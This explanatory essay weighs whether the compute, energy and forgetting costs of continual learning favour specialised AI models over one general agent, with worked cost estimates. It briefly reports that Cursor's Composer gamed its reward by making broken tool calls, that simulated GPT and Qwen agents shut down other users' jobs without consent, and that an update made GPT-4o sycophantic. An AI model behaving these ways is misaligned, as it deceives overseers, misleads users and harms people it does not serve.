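# Do the costs of continual learning favour specialised AI services over one general agent?

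## The question and the argument in six premises

Continual learning is the ability of an AI model to keep learning from new experience after its initial training without losing the abilities it already has. Most models in use in 2026 lack it. A developer trains a model, freezes it, and runs the frozen version for everyone until a newer one replaces it. If models are to keep learning after release, each round of learning will cost money, and so will the damage that new learning does to earlier learning. Those costs affect whether advanced AI will be one general system that learns everything or many specialised systems that each learn one kind of work. Some writers think the costs favour specialised systems.

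### How a model learns, and why it then stops

A neural network is made of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the other. The weights (also called parameters) start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the network's output becomes useful. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI publication Transformer, equates learning with this adjustment of weights. Whatever a model has learned is stored in its final weights.

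Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. "Serving" means running a trained model for its users, which does not change the model's weights. *Scute* (Walker and Baraniuk, 2026) describes how the model first takes in the whole prompt in one step, then produces its answer one token per step. At every step, the machine handles tokens from many people's requests together. This batching makes each request cheaper, provided the requests run on the same weights.

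*The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, 2025) describes a model served this way as a snapshot of the world at the time of its training. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, 2026) explains what this means for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. An agent that works out a difficult request today starts from zero when the same request comes back tomorrow. Chat products seem to remember their users because they keep notes in a separate database and put the relevant ones into the context window, the stretch of text that a model can take in at once. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, writing down what went wrong, and handing the notes to a new student who has never held the instrument.

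Developers have good reasons to freeze a model's weights. The same weights hold both old and new material, so an update (one round of changing the weights with new data) can wipe out earlier abilities. Researchers call this forgetting, or "catastrophic forgetting" when the loss is sudden and large. Developers also have testing to consider, because between release and retirement a model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside body's approval, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats the loss of that certification, rather than computer time, as the main constraint on learning in deployment. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues similarly criticise safety evaluators for testing the version about to be released and assuming that it will not change.

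Even a centrally managed update can go wrong. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began replacing it with an earlier version three days later. A model that changed with every conversation would have no obvious earlier version to restore. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* adds that an operator can delete a harmful document from a model's external notes, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from its weights.

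Freezing is a matter of degree, though. Providers typically update deployed models centrally every few weeks or months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a much faster cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version of its coding model, Composer. It converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the result, and releases it if nothing important has got worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages after such training, and slightly more of the model's edits survived in their code. Composer also learned to exploit flaws in the training. For example, Cursor at first discarded examples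 with incorrect tool calls, so Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty.

Composer only does programming, and it is updated in steps, with a test before each one. A more ambitious goal is a model that learns on the job, as a new employee does. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three places where such learning could happen: the context window, where it is lost when the session ends; stored notes, which persist; and the model's weights. The argument about cost concerns the weights. A developer who lets them change must also decide whether to update each user's copy separately or put all the lessons into one central model.

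### Four meanings of "one or many"

The unified agent is at one end of the range. It is a general system that can pursue goals across many fields, and its copies share one set of weights, so all of them can use what one learns. Modular services are at the other end. They are separately trained and updated systems with bounded tasks that work together through interfaces. The contrast combines four choices: how many sets of weights, separate streams of updates, goals and owners there are. Existing systems already combine these choices in unusual ways.

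Take a platform that serves one general model to a thousand business customers, each with private changes. Giving every customer a full copy would be wasteful, so the platform keeps one frozen base model and trains an adapter for each customer, a small set of added weights. The usual kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Where a layer of the base model multiplies its input *x* by a large matrix of weights *W*, LoRA adds a correction made from two thin matrices *A* and *B* and a scaling number *c*:

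output = *xW* + *c*·*xAB*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 (*A* has 16 columns and *B* has 16 rows) holds about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. The machine computes *xW* once for a whole batch of customers and then adds each customer's small correction. *S-LoRA* (2023) showed that one machine could serve thousands of such adapters. Walker and Baraniuk extended the method to other kinds of adapter and ran between 64 and 1,024 of them on one graphics processor. But a customer whose changes need a whole new *W* can no longer share the batch.

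Instagram is close to the reverse, because one company runs many models and updates them on separate schedules. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) describes more than a thousand models behind the one app. Some rank the posts in a feed, while others choose which comments to show, which notifications count as important, or whom a user might want to tag. Eventually there were too many models for Meta's own engineers to keep track of. Meta then built a central registry of each model's purpose and importance, gave each team a quota of computing capacity, and automated the launch of new models, which rose from a few a week to more than ten.

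Agents with the same weights can still have different goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated groups of 4 to 16 researchers who shared an overnight token budget too small for all their jobs. In one arrangement, a single agent served everybody. In the other, each researcher had a separate agent, all running on the same model, and the agents could message each other. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value and the team achieved 30%. Teams built on GPT and Qwen models shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, which the Opus 5 agents never did. The two arrangements used identical weights but differed in whom each agent served and which requests it saw at the start.

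| | Private adapters on one base | Instagram's models | Agents sharing a token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One large shared set, plus a small set per customer | More than a thousand sets | One set per team |
| Updates | A separate stream for each customer | A separate stream for each model | None during the task |
| Goals | Each customer's own | Many narrow predictions, one company's aims | Each user's own |
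| Owners | One platform, many customers | One company | One developer, many users |

### The six premises

The case for expecting modular AI runs as follows.

1. **Updating a very large model takes much compute and energy.** Training has to run new data through the model and then adjust its weights, and a larger model means more arithmetic for every token of data.
2. **Forgetting makes the cost rise with breadth.** A model that can do more has more to lose from each update, so its developer must spend more on protecting or restoring old abilities. One common protection is replay, which mixes old training data into the update.
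3. **No cheap way round this exists for one large model.** If adapters, small doses of replay or changes to a few selected weights could keep a general model current at little expense, the first two premises would lose their force.
4. **Specialists escape the cost at equal ability.** The last three words matter. A narrow model that is cheap to update but does its job worse than the general model would not be a fair comparison.
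5. **The saving exceeds what separation loses.** Separate models do not automatically share lessons, someone has to coordinate them, and they give up some of the economies of serving everyone on the same weights.
6. **Separate models mean separate agents and dispersed power.** Many models would then also be many actors, with no single system or owner in control.

A toy calculation shows how the cost premises fit together. Suppose teaching a model one lesson costs *k* for every field the model covers, whether because it has more weights to adjust or because it has more old knowledge to protect. Teaching a lesson to a general model that covers *B* fields then costs *kB*. If *n* specialists split the work, each covering *B*/*n* fields, a lesson that matters to only one of them costs *kB*/*n*. With a hundred specialists, teaching one of them about a change in one country's tax forms costs a hundredth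 as much as teaching it to the general model.

Some lessons concern more than one specialist. If *s* of them need the same lesson, the developer has to teach it *s* times, at a total cost of *s*·*kB*/*n*, and when all of them need it, the saving disappears. A better way of checking one's own work, or a new rule against helping with fraud, might well be such a lesson. The saving also depends on cost rising with breadth. If a lesson costs the same *k* in a broad model as in a narrow one, teaching it costs *k* with one general model and *sk* with *s* specialists, so splitting never saves anything. Premise 5 must also cover the expense of coordinating and serving a hundred models, which this calculation leaves out.

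The first five premises, if true, establish only that many models would be cheaper than one. The sixth connects cost to power. This step needs its own premise because many models can have one owner, as Instagram's thousand models do. Writers on AI risk call a world unipolar when one AI system, or whoever controls it, holds decisive power, and multipolar when several do.

### Who holds what

Different writers hold different parts of this argument. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026), a position piece by a company that builds infrastructure for serving many specialised models, claims that continual learning costs more the more general a model is. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue for specialisation on grounds of performance. Given finite energy, a system that uses it on a few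 tasks will outperform one that spreads it over very many, much as natural selection tends to favour organisms adapted to their niche. They regard human generality as an illusion that arises because people cannot see what they are unable to do. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that under real limits it can learn only a tiny fraction of that.

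Bell and colleagues give the fullest picture of a modular future. They divide continual learning into three kinds. Continual pre-training refreshes a large model's broad knowledge, and they expect it to remain mostly the business of industrial laboratories and cloud providers, which have the data and computers for it. Continual fine-tuning applies a stream of small, task-specific updates, often through adapters. They have the most hope for the third kind, "continual compositionality and orchestration", in which an orchestrator sends each query to suitable specialised modules and combines their answers. The combination changes as new tools and modules appear. They think the first two kinds are too slow when a useful adjustment may be needed within minutes, so they conclude that the future of AI lies in "an ecosystem of continually evolving and interacting models."

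Their reasons only partly overlap with the six premises. They cite the expense of retraining, but they also rely on gains from coordination, comparing a group of diverse agents to a society that solves problems its best individuals could not. They also object to leaving advanced AI in the hands of the few firms able to train it. Their modules are not fully separate, since they might exchange weights, internal representations or training data as well as finished answers. Developers would train the modules once and then reuse them, and much of the rapid adaptation would happen in how the system combines them.

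Patel, also writing in June 2025, expects the same advance to have the opposite result. Because copies of a model can "amalgamate their learnings", he argues, a single AI would in effect learn every job in the economy. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a human in any white-collar role. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that his own even-odds date was the end of 2028. In that scenario the change is gradual, with developers adding a training run on new workplace data every week and later every day.

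## What one update costs in compute and energy

A developer that trains its model on new workplace data every day, as in *AI 2027*, uses compute and energy for each update. The number of weights the model uses for each token and the number of tokens it learns from give a fair estimate of the compute. The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication.

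### Reading a token and learning from it

Nearly all of a language model's computation consists of multiplying lists of numbers by matrices of weights. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model that uses *N* weights needs about 2*N* operations to read or write a token.

Learning begins with the same reading. The model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the real one. The program then works backwards through the model's layers to find the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, breaks this backward pass into two matrix products per layer. One gives the gradient for the layer's own weights, and the other carries the error back to the layer before. Each takes as many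 operations as the reading did:

reading = 2*N* operations per token

learning = 2*N* + 2*N* + 2*N* = 6*N* operations per token

Training on *D* tokens takes a total of 6*ND* operations, a formula that the research group EleutherAI also gives. Training on a text takes about three times as much compute as running the model on it. A developer that trained its model on every token it served would therefore roughly quadruple its compute use, while training on one token in a hundred would add 3%.

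In a sparse expert model, *N* is the number of active parameters. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) counts two operations per active parameter for each token, and *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) applies the threefold rule to training such models. Extra experts that stay idle for most tokens add almost no arithmetic.

The 6*N* estimate is too low in two situations that a model learning on the job would often meet. The first is learning from long records. Attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the earlier ones, takes more compute per token as a text gets longer. How To Scale Your Model calculates that attention increases the compute by a fraction *T*/8*d*, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens and *d* is the width of the model (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). With a width of 8,192, attention doubles the compute at about 65,000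 tokens and triples it at about 131,000, lengths that an agent's record of one long job can easily reach. The second situation is updating on only a few examples at a time. Epoch AI, another research group, finds that the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass when the program handles many examples at once, but up to three times as much with small batches. Learning from each conversation as it ends could therefore take up to 8*N* operations per token.

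### Memory, practice attempts and tests

Training also needs far more memory than serving because it stores extra numbers for every weight. With Adam, the usual optimiser (the part of the program that calculates how far to move each weight), training stores four numbers per weight: the weight itself, its current gradient, a running average of past gradients, and a running average of their squares. At four bytes each, these take up 16 bytes per weight, while serving needs two bytes or fewer.

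Training a sparse model takes memory for all its experts, including the idle ones. If the model stores a trillion weights, its training state takes up 16 terabytes. That fills 200 accelerators (the chips that run AI models) with 80 gigabytes of memory each, whereas 25 could hold the same model for serving. A specialist with 8 billion weights would need only two for its training state. Intermediate results take up more memory. *How To Scale Your Model* puts them at 84 terabytes for a large model that learns from 4 million tokens at a time, if the program keeps them all. Developers usually keep only some and recompute the rest, which saves memory but requires more arithmetic.

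Adapters reduce memory use much more than they reduce arithmetic. The optimiser keeps records only for the small added matrices, but every token must still pass through the frozen base model, and the error must still travel back through it. Training skips only the gradient for the base model's weights, which leaves about 4*N* of the 6*N*. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates emissions from training, also counts the frozen weights, at a rate between 0.2 and 0.5 depending on the task and the software.

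Reinforcement learning needs extra compute because the model generates the attempts it learns from, called rollouts. A checker scores each attempt at a task, and the training program then makes the steps in better attempts more likely. Generating a token takes 2*N* operations and learning from it takes 6*N*, so rollouts should account for a quarter of the work. In practice their share of the time can be larger, because the model writes one token after another and leaves much of the machine's arithmetic capacity idle. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) itemises one run of WebRL, a method that trained a 70-billion-parameter model to operate websites. The run took about 154 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 accelerators, with 48 hours for rollouts and 86 for adjusting the weights. The remaining 20 hours went to initial training on demonstrations, creating tasks and scoring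 attempts.

Reinforcement learning also needs many attempts. On the text adventure Zork 1, Li and colleagues tried seven configurations of GRPO, a common method that makes several attempts at each problem and rewards those that beat the group's average. The best averaged 40.7 points and used 3,200 games. Their method, which stores experience instead of changing weights, averaged 42.1 points with the same base model over 50 games.

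Then the developer has to test the result. EFRE, the method in *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), includes a small test in every update. It keeps the model frozen and improves a collection of prompts for different kinds of work. A rewritten prompt replaces the old one only if it does better on the new data and keeps at least 90% of the old score on up to 20 stored examples. Without the limit on lost performance, the average loss on earlier tasks after the last stage grew from 0.3 to 2.6 points. A general model in public use needs a much larger test, and the developer has to run all of it even after a small update.

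### A worked example

Take a general model with 50 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the top of the range that *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* gives for language models. Its initial training took

6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

An update on 10 billion new tokens, about as much text as 100,000 books, takes 3 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.05% of the number used in the initial training.

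*Resource Accounting for Transformer Models* gives the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 accelerator as about 990 trillion operations per second. To convert operations into hours, energy and cost, we assume that training achieves 40% of that speed, or about 400 trillion. We also assume that each accelerator, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts and rents for $4 an hour. The table includes an 8-billion-parameter specialist for comparison, and the replay rows add one old token for every new one.

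| Job | Tokens | Operations | Accelerator-hours | Megawatt-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One update of the specialist | 10 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 330 | 0.5 | $1,300 |
| One update of the general model | 10 billion | 3 × 10²¹ | 2,100 | 2.9 | $8,300 |
| The general model's update with replay | 20 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 4,200 | 5.8 | $17,000 |
| The update with replay, daily for a year | 7.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 million | 2,100 | $6.1 million |
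| Full retraining of the general model | 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 million | 5,800 | $17 million |

A thousand accelerators would finish the general model's update in about two hours. The update would use roughly as much electricity as an American household does in three months. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $230, less than 3% of the cost of renting the accelerators, so most of the expense is for the machines.

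A year of daily updates with replay costs a little over a third as much as retraining the model once from scratch. Retraining it from scratch every day would cost about $6 billion a year, a thousand times as much as the daily updates. This saving depends on the updates working and including enough replay.

Testing adds little compute when the update is large. A test suite in which the model reads and writes a billion tokens takes 10²⁰ operations, about 3% of what the update takes. Since writing uses the machines less efficiently, the real share might be several times that. Human review would be extra, and the developer may need several trial updates before one is good enough to release.

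### How the example compares with real models

The example is close in size to two openly available models from 2025. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, an online discussion, puts the initial training of DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations each, on 15 trillion tokens. It lists 37 billion active parameters for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and 30 billion for Kimi K2, so 6*ND* gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

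The leading American companies usually keep such figures secret, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These included models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some used considerably less. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, according to the forum user backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Under the assumptions above, 10²⁶ operations would take 69 million accelerator-hours and 97,000 megawatt-hours, and cost about $280 million. An update that used 0.05% as much compute would cost $140,000.

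In a comment on the same post, Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. He also guesses that the Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters. If he is right, learning from 10 billion tokens would take nine times as many operations as in the worked example, use 26 megawatt-hours and cost $75,000. A company that can afford the initial training could easily pay that, but it would be a large sum for a small firm.

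The total for a finished training run omits the work that led up to it. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, argues that the compute of a single run has become a poor guide to a model's ability, although compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. The same applies to updates, so a developer that tries twenty data mixtures at full size before releasing one uses the compute of twenty updates.

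### What it cost to adapt two sets of agents

Estimates from 6*ND* cannot replace actual cost figures. Two papers from 2026 give such figures for teaching language models new tasks, and both compare changing the weights with leaving them frozen.

Li and colleagues' method, JitRL, stores situations from past attempts with the action taken and how well things went afterwards. When the agent meets a similar situation, the program estimates how much better or worse each possible action did than the average, and raises or lowers the model's preference for it accordingly. In the paper's comparison, JitRL cost $290 and WebRL about $9,900. A version of JitRL's agent that doesn't learn cost $200, so learning added $90.

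That comparison favours JitRL because the two methods used different models. The $290 version of JitRL ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and completed 60% of the test tasks, while WebRL ran on Llama 3.1 70B, an older model from Meta, and completed 46%. Li and colleagues also ran both methods on Llama, with separate phases for training and testing. WebRL then completed 46.1% of the tasks and JitRL 40.9%, compared with 12.7% for the untrained model. JitRL therefore achieved about 84% of WebRL's improvement for 2% of the money. Even these costs are of different kinds, since WebRL's is an estimated rent for accelerators and JitRL's is a charge for tokens.

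Liu and colleagues taught the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B three subjects in a row: using software tools, answering questions about financial reports, and biology. They priced accelerator time at $2 an hour and excluded the final evaluation from the totals. Training on demonstrations took 18.2 accelerator-hours, while GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, took 75.6, about four times as many. A method called EFRE took 6.8 accelerator-hours. SDPO, which trains a model to imitate the answers it gives after seeing feedback, matched EFRE's average score at seven times the cost.

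| Base model | Method | What changes | Cost | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (Li and colleagues) | Demonstrations | Weights | $640 | 23.0% |
| | WebRL | Weights | $9,900 | 46.1% |
| | JitRL | Stored experience | $200 | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-8B (Liu and colleagues) | Demonstrations | Weights | $36 | 34.9% |
| | GRPO | Weights | $151 | 55.6% |
| | SDPO | Weights | $101 | 58.7% |
| | EFRE | Prompts | $14 | 58.8% |

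The tasks, hardware and training methods behind the $9,900 and $151 figures all differ, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of model size. Within each paper, the choice of method changed the cost of updating the same model by a factor of four or more, and by a factor of fifteen in Li and colleagues' paper. The specialist in the worked example costs a sixth as much to update as the general model, so a developer could easily lose the whole saving by choosing a more expensive method.

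### Who shares the bill

Changing the weights is mostly a fixed cost, which the developer pays once and which benefits every later user. Stored experience costs less initially, but the agent has to look it up every time. If JitRL's extra $90 recurred each time somebody ran the full set of tasks, a $9,900 update would pay for itself after 110 runs. A popular product would reach that number quickly, but a firm with an occasional task might never reach it.

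In the worked example, a year of daily updates with replay costs $6.1 million, or about 6 cents per user when spread over 100 million users. A firm with a thousand employees would pay $6,100 per employee to update a private copy in the same way.

But few firms of that size produce 10 billion useful tokens a day. Suppose this one produces 10 million. Learning from them takes 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or two accelerator-hours, and costs about $8. The billion-token test costs at least $280, about 33 times as much as the learning. The firm also needs access to the 200 accelerators that hold the training state of a trillion-weight model, even if the computation lasts less than a minute. A private update of a large model is expensive mainly because of these fixed costs. A specialist with 8 billion weights fits on two accelerators, and the same test costs about $45.

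Small models therefore take less compute to update, but how much this matters depends on who is paying. For a firm that updates its own copy, the difference can determine which model it chooses, although an adapter may remove much of that difference. For a developer that serves millions of people, a specialist saves $7,000 on an update, but the cost of the whole update is too small to noticeably affect the product's price. The developer would also have to create the specialists first. Training a hundred 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 20 trillion tokens each would take 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, sixteen times as many as training the general model. Making them all from copies of one small base model would avoid most of that compute.

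Premise 1 is right that an update takes more compute when the model has more active parameters. But the 6*ND* formula has no term for the number of subjects a model covers, so training on a given number of tokens takes the same compute in a broad model as in a narrow one with the same number of active parameters. Breadth adds compute only if it requires a larger model, more testing or more replay, and replay could make the greatest difference. If the general model needed to replay nine old tokens for each new one, instead of one, a year of daily updates would cost $30 million, nearly twice as much as retraining it from scratch.

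## Forgetting, and whether it grows with a model's breadth

An update has to replay more old data when the new data would otherwise do more damage. Premise 2 is that this damage grows with a model's breadth. To test this, we first need to know how training a model on one subject can change its answers about another.

### How a new lesson harms an old one

Training sums up a model's errors on a task in one number, the loss. To learn a new task, the training program moves the weights a small step against the gradient of that task's loss:

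change in weights = −(step size) × (new gradient)

The old task has a gradient too. Multiplying each entry of the old gradient by the change in the matching weight, and adding up the results, gives the approximate effect on the old task:

change in old loss ≈ −(step size) × (old gradient · new gradient)

The dot stands for the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the dot product is positive and the new lesson also improves performance on the old task. If they point in opposite directions, the loss on the old task rises, and if they are at right angles, performance on the old task doesn't change.

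In a simple example, a model has two weights, both equal to 1. It multiplies each of two inputs by its weight and adds the results. The old lesson is that the inputs (1, 2) should give 4. The model gives 3, so its loss, half the squared error, is 0.5. The gradient of the loss is the error, −1, times the inputs, or (−1, −2). The table shows how the old loss changes after one step of size 0.01 towards each of three new lessons.

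| New lesson | New gradient | Dot product with old gradient | Predicted change in old loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) should give 5 | (−4, −2) | 8 | −0.08 | −0.0768 |
| (2, 1) should give 1 | (4, 2) | −8 | +0.08 | +0.0832 |
| (2, −1) should give 3 | (−4, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predictions are slightly off because the gradient changes as the weights move. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026) gives the exact formula, which adds a term for the curvature of the old loss. Curvature matters most when the model has already fully learned the old task, because the gradient of the old loss is then zero.

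Suppose the old lesson had been that (1, 2) should give 3, which the model already gets right. One step towards "(2, 1) should give 1" now raises the old loss by only 0.0032. But the model needs many steps to learn the new lesson, and the rise in the old loss grows with the square of the distance the weights move. By the end, the weights have moved 20 times as far as in the first step, so the old loss has risen 400 times as much, by 1.28.

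Yet the weights −1/3 and 5/3 would satisfy both lessons exactly. Training on the new lesson alone misses that solution because the new data include nothing from the old lesson. Training on both would find it, which is why replay works. If a third lesson were added, two weights usually could not satisfy all three exactly. A model can therefore forget even when it has the capacity to retain every lesson, and some forgetting is unavoidable once it lacks that capacity.

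Störk works out when some loss of performance is unavoidable. Tasks that use separate directions in the model's internal features need not harm each other. If they share a direction and make conflicting demands on it, a single set of weights cannot fully fit both. In one test of such a conflict, ordinary training raised the loss on the old task by 13.94, while a method that protected the old task left an error of 13.94 on the new one.

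The conflict disappears if the input shows which task applies. For example, a general model does not have to compromise between German and Austrian tax rules when the question names the country. Störk's experiments mostly use very small models, some with only 24 features, so they illustrate the logic better than they indicate how large the effect would be in a language model.

*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traces part of the forgetting in real language models to the output embedding, a list of weights for each token that helps determine how likely the model is to predict it. Each training step makes the correct next token more likely and all the others less likely. During training on Korean text, tokens that are common in English but absent from the Korean are therefore pushed down at every step and never back up. The optimiser Adam makes this worse by enlarging tiny changes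 that always go the same way. When Han and colleagues froze the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients, forgetting fell by 31% to 51% in five of six settings, and the models learned Korean just as well.

### Losing the ability to learn

Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long sequence of tasks, each of which required the network to tell two categories apart. They scored the network on the newest task, so forgetting earlier ones did not lower its score. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear network.

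Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, reported the same kind of decline in reinforcement learning and across many variations of network and training method. They found that only algorithms that kept adding random variation preserved plasticity indefinitely. One of these keeps resetting a small fraction of the network's less-used units. Prakash, He and colleagues, in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, later found that before a network fails to learn a new task, its loss becomes nearly flat in most directions, so following the gradient achieves little.

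These experiments varied the length of training but not the breadth of the model. A specialist updated daily for ten years goes through about 3,650 updates, as many as a general model on the same schedule. The specialist also degrades, although it costs less to replace.

Large language models may be less vulnerable than the networks in these experiments. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a blog post by an AI researcher, points out that common training techniques substantially reduce loss of plasticity, and that abrupt switches between tasks may cause some of it. The post also argues that training language models in several stages on very different data, as developers do, would not work if each stage badly damaged either old knowledge or the ability to learn.

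### The argument that cost scales with generality

Charles O'Neill and Harry Partridge of Baseten made the strongest case for premise 2 in February 2026. Baseten sells the service of running specialised models, so it stands to gain if they are right. They consider continual learning "essentially solved" for narrow tasks such as summarising documents, where a company can collect examples and retrain. It is harder for an AI employee, because nobody can list all its tasks in advance and it may have to keep following an instruction it heard only once.

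The central idea comes from Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who also writes about the brain. On this view, a long-term memory contains pointers to representations, not a full copy of an experience. Representations are the patterns of activity that stand for things such as a friend or a car. Continual learning keeps changing those patterns, so old pointers gradually stop leading to the right ones. A system could refresh all its memories after every change, but this takes more work the more it remembers.

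The same problem affects any two parts of a system that learn separately. In O'Neill and Partridge's example, module A sends signal X for "danger" and module B learns what X means. Then an update makes A send Y instead, while B still responds to X. The remedy is to freeze the interface, meaning the signals that pass between the modules. Each module can then keep changing internally as long as it translates to and from the frozen signals. O'Neill and Partridge believe that brains do something like this after childhood.

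They conclude that a general model has far more to keep consistent than a specialist, and that this overhead grows more than proportionally with the model's scope. A model that handles only insurance claims can update freely because there is little else to disturb. Existing remedies either confine an update to a few weights or freeze part of the system, and they think neither removes the underlying tension. They therefore expect thousands and eventually millions of specialised models that exchange requests through APIs (fixed interfaces between programs) and share no weights.

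The piece contains no measurements and does not derive the faster-than-proportional growth, but it could follow from simple assumptions. If a model covers *B* fields, each field receives one lesson, and each lesson disturbs every other field, there are *B*(*B* − 1) disturbances to repair, or 90 for ten fields and 9,900 for a hundred.

The count depends on every lesson disturbing every field. If a lesson disturbs only *m* closely related fields, the total is *Bm*, and the disturbance per lesson stays the same however broad the model becomes. Splitting the model would then save little, because the related fields would probably end up in the same specialist. For example, learning about a change in insurance law is most likely to disrupt what a model already knows about insurance law. Image recognition provides some evidence for this pattern. *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic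 Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which forgetting was worst between tasks of intermediate similarity and smaller between unrelated ones.

Drift threatens separate models as well. Bell and colleagues suggest that future modules might exchange internal representations, and an update to one module could then cause errors in others that use its representations. O'Neill and Partridge's specialists would avoid this if they communicated in text, because ordinary words keep their meaning when a model's weights change. Layers inside a single network also exchange internal representations, but training adjusts the layers together, so an update that changes one layer's output can also correct the layers that use it. This correction only covers representations that the training data use, so rarely used knowledge remains vulnerable to drift.

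### Room for new lessons, and help from old ones

A larger network has more directions its weights can move in without affecting old tasks. For two random directions among *n* weights, the typical cosine of the angle between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is 1/√*n*, which is 0.71 for two weights and 0.001 for a million. Real gradients are not random, because different tasks share some features, but *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) found that a network's width had a surprisingly large effect on forgetting. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* attributes part of this effect to wider networks having gradients that change fewer weights and are closer to right angles with each other.

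Shared features can also make new learning easier. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. If a general model's knowledge helps it in the same way, it has to change less to learn a new task.

Smaller changes should mean less forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared many ways of training a model on a new task and measured how far each one shifted the model's output probabilities on that task. In language models, the size of the shift accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. However, according to the blog post, this kind of transfer is the weakest part of continual learning in current language models, which do not learn an entirely new field as efficiently as their broad training might suggest. Their head start is probably smaller than a mathematician's.

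### What happens in larger models

Early experiments on model size and forgetting gave opposite answers. Ramasesh and colleagues first trained image models on about 14 million pictures in 26,000 categories, a broad initial stage called pretraining. They then taught each model to distinguish five kinds of object, followed by five others. A model with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first five, while one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%. In the larger models, the internal patterns for different kinds of object were also more distinct from one another. Size gave no clear benefit to models that had not been pretrained.

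Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found that larger models forgot more. They trained four sizes of the language model BLOOMZ on five writing tasks in a row, including simplifying text and composing headlines. Scores on exam questions from many subjects fell by an average of 9.5% from their starting level for the model with 1.1 billion weights, and by 18.4% for the one with 7.1 billion.

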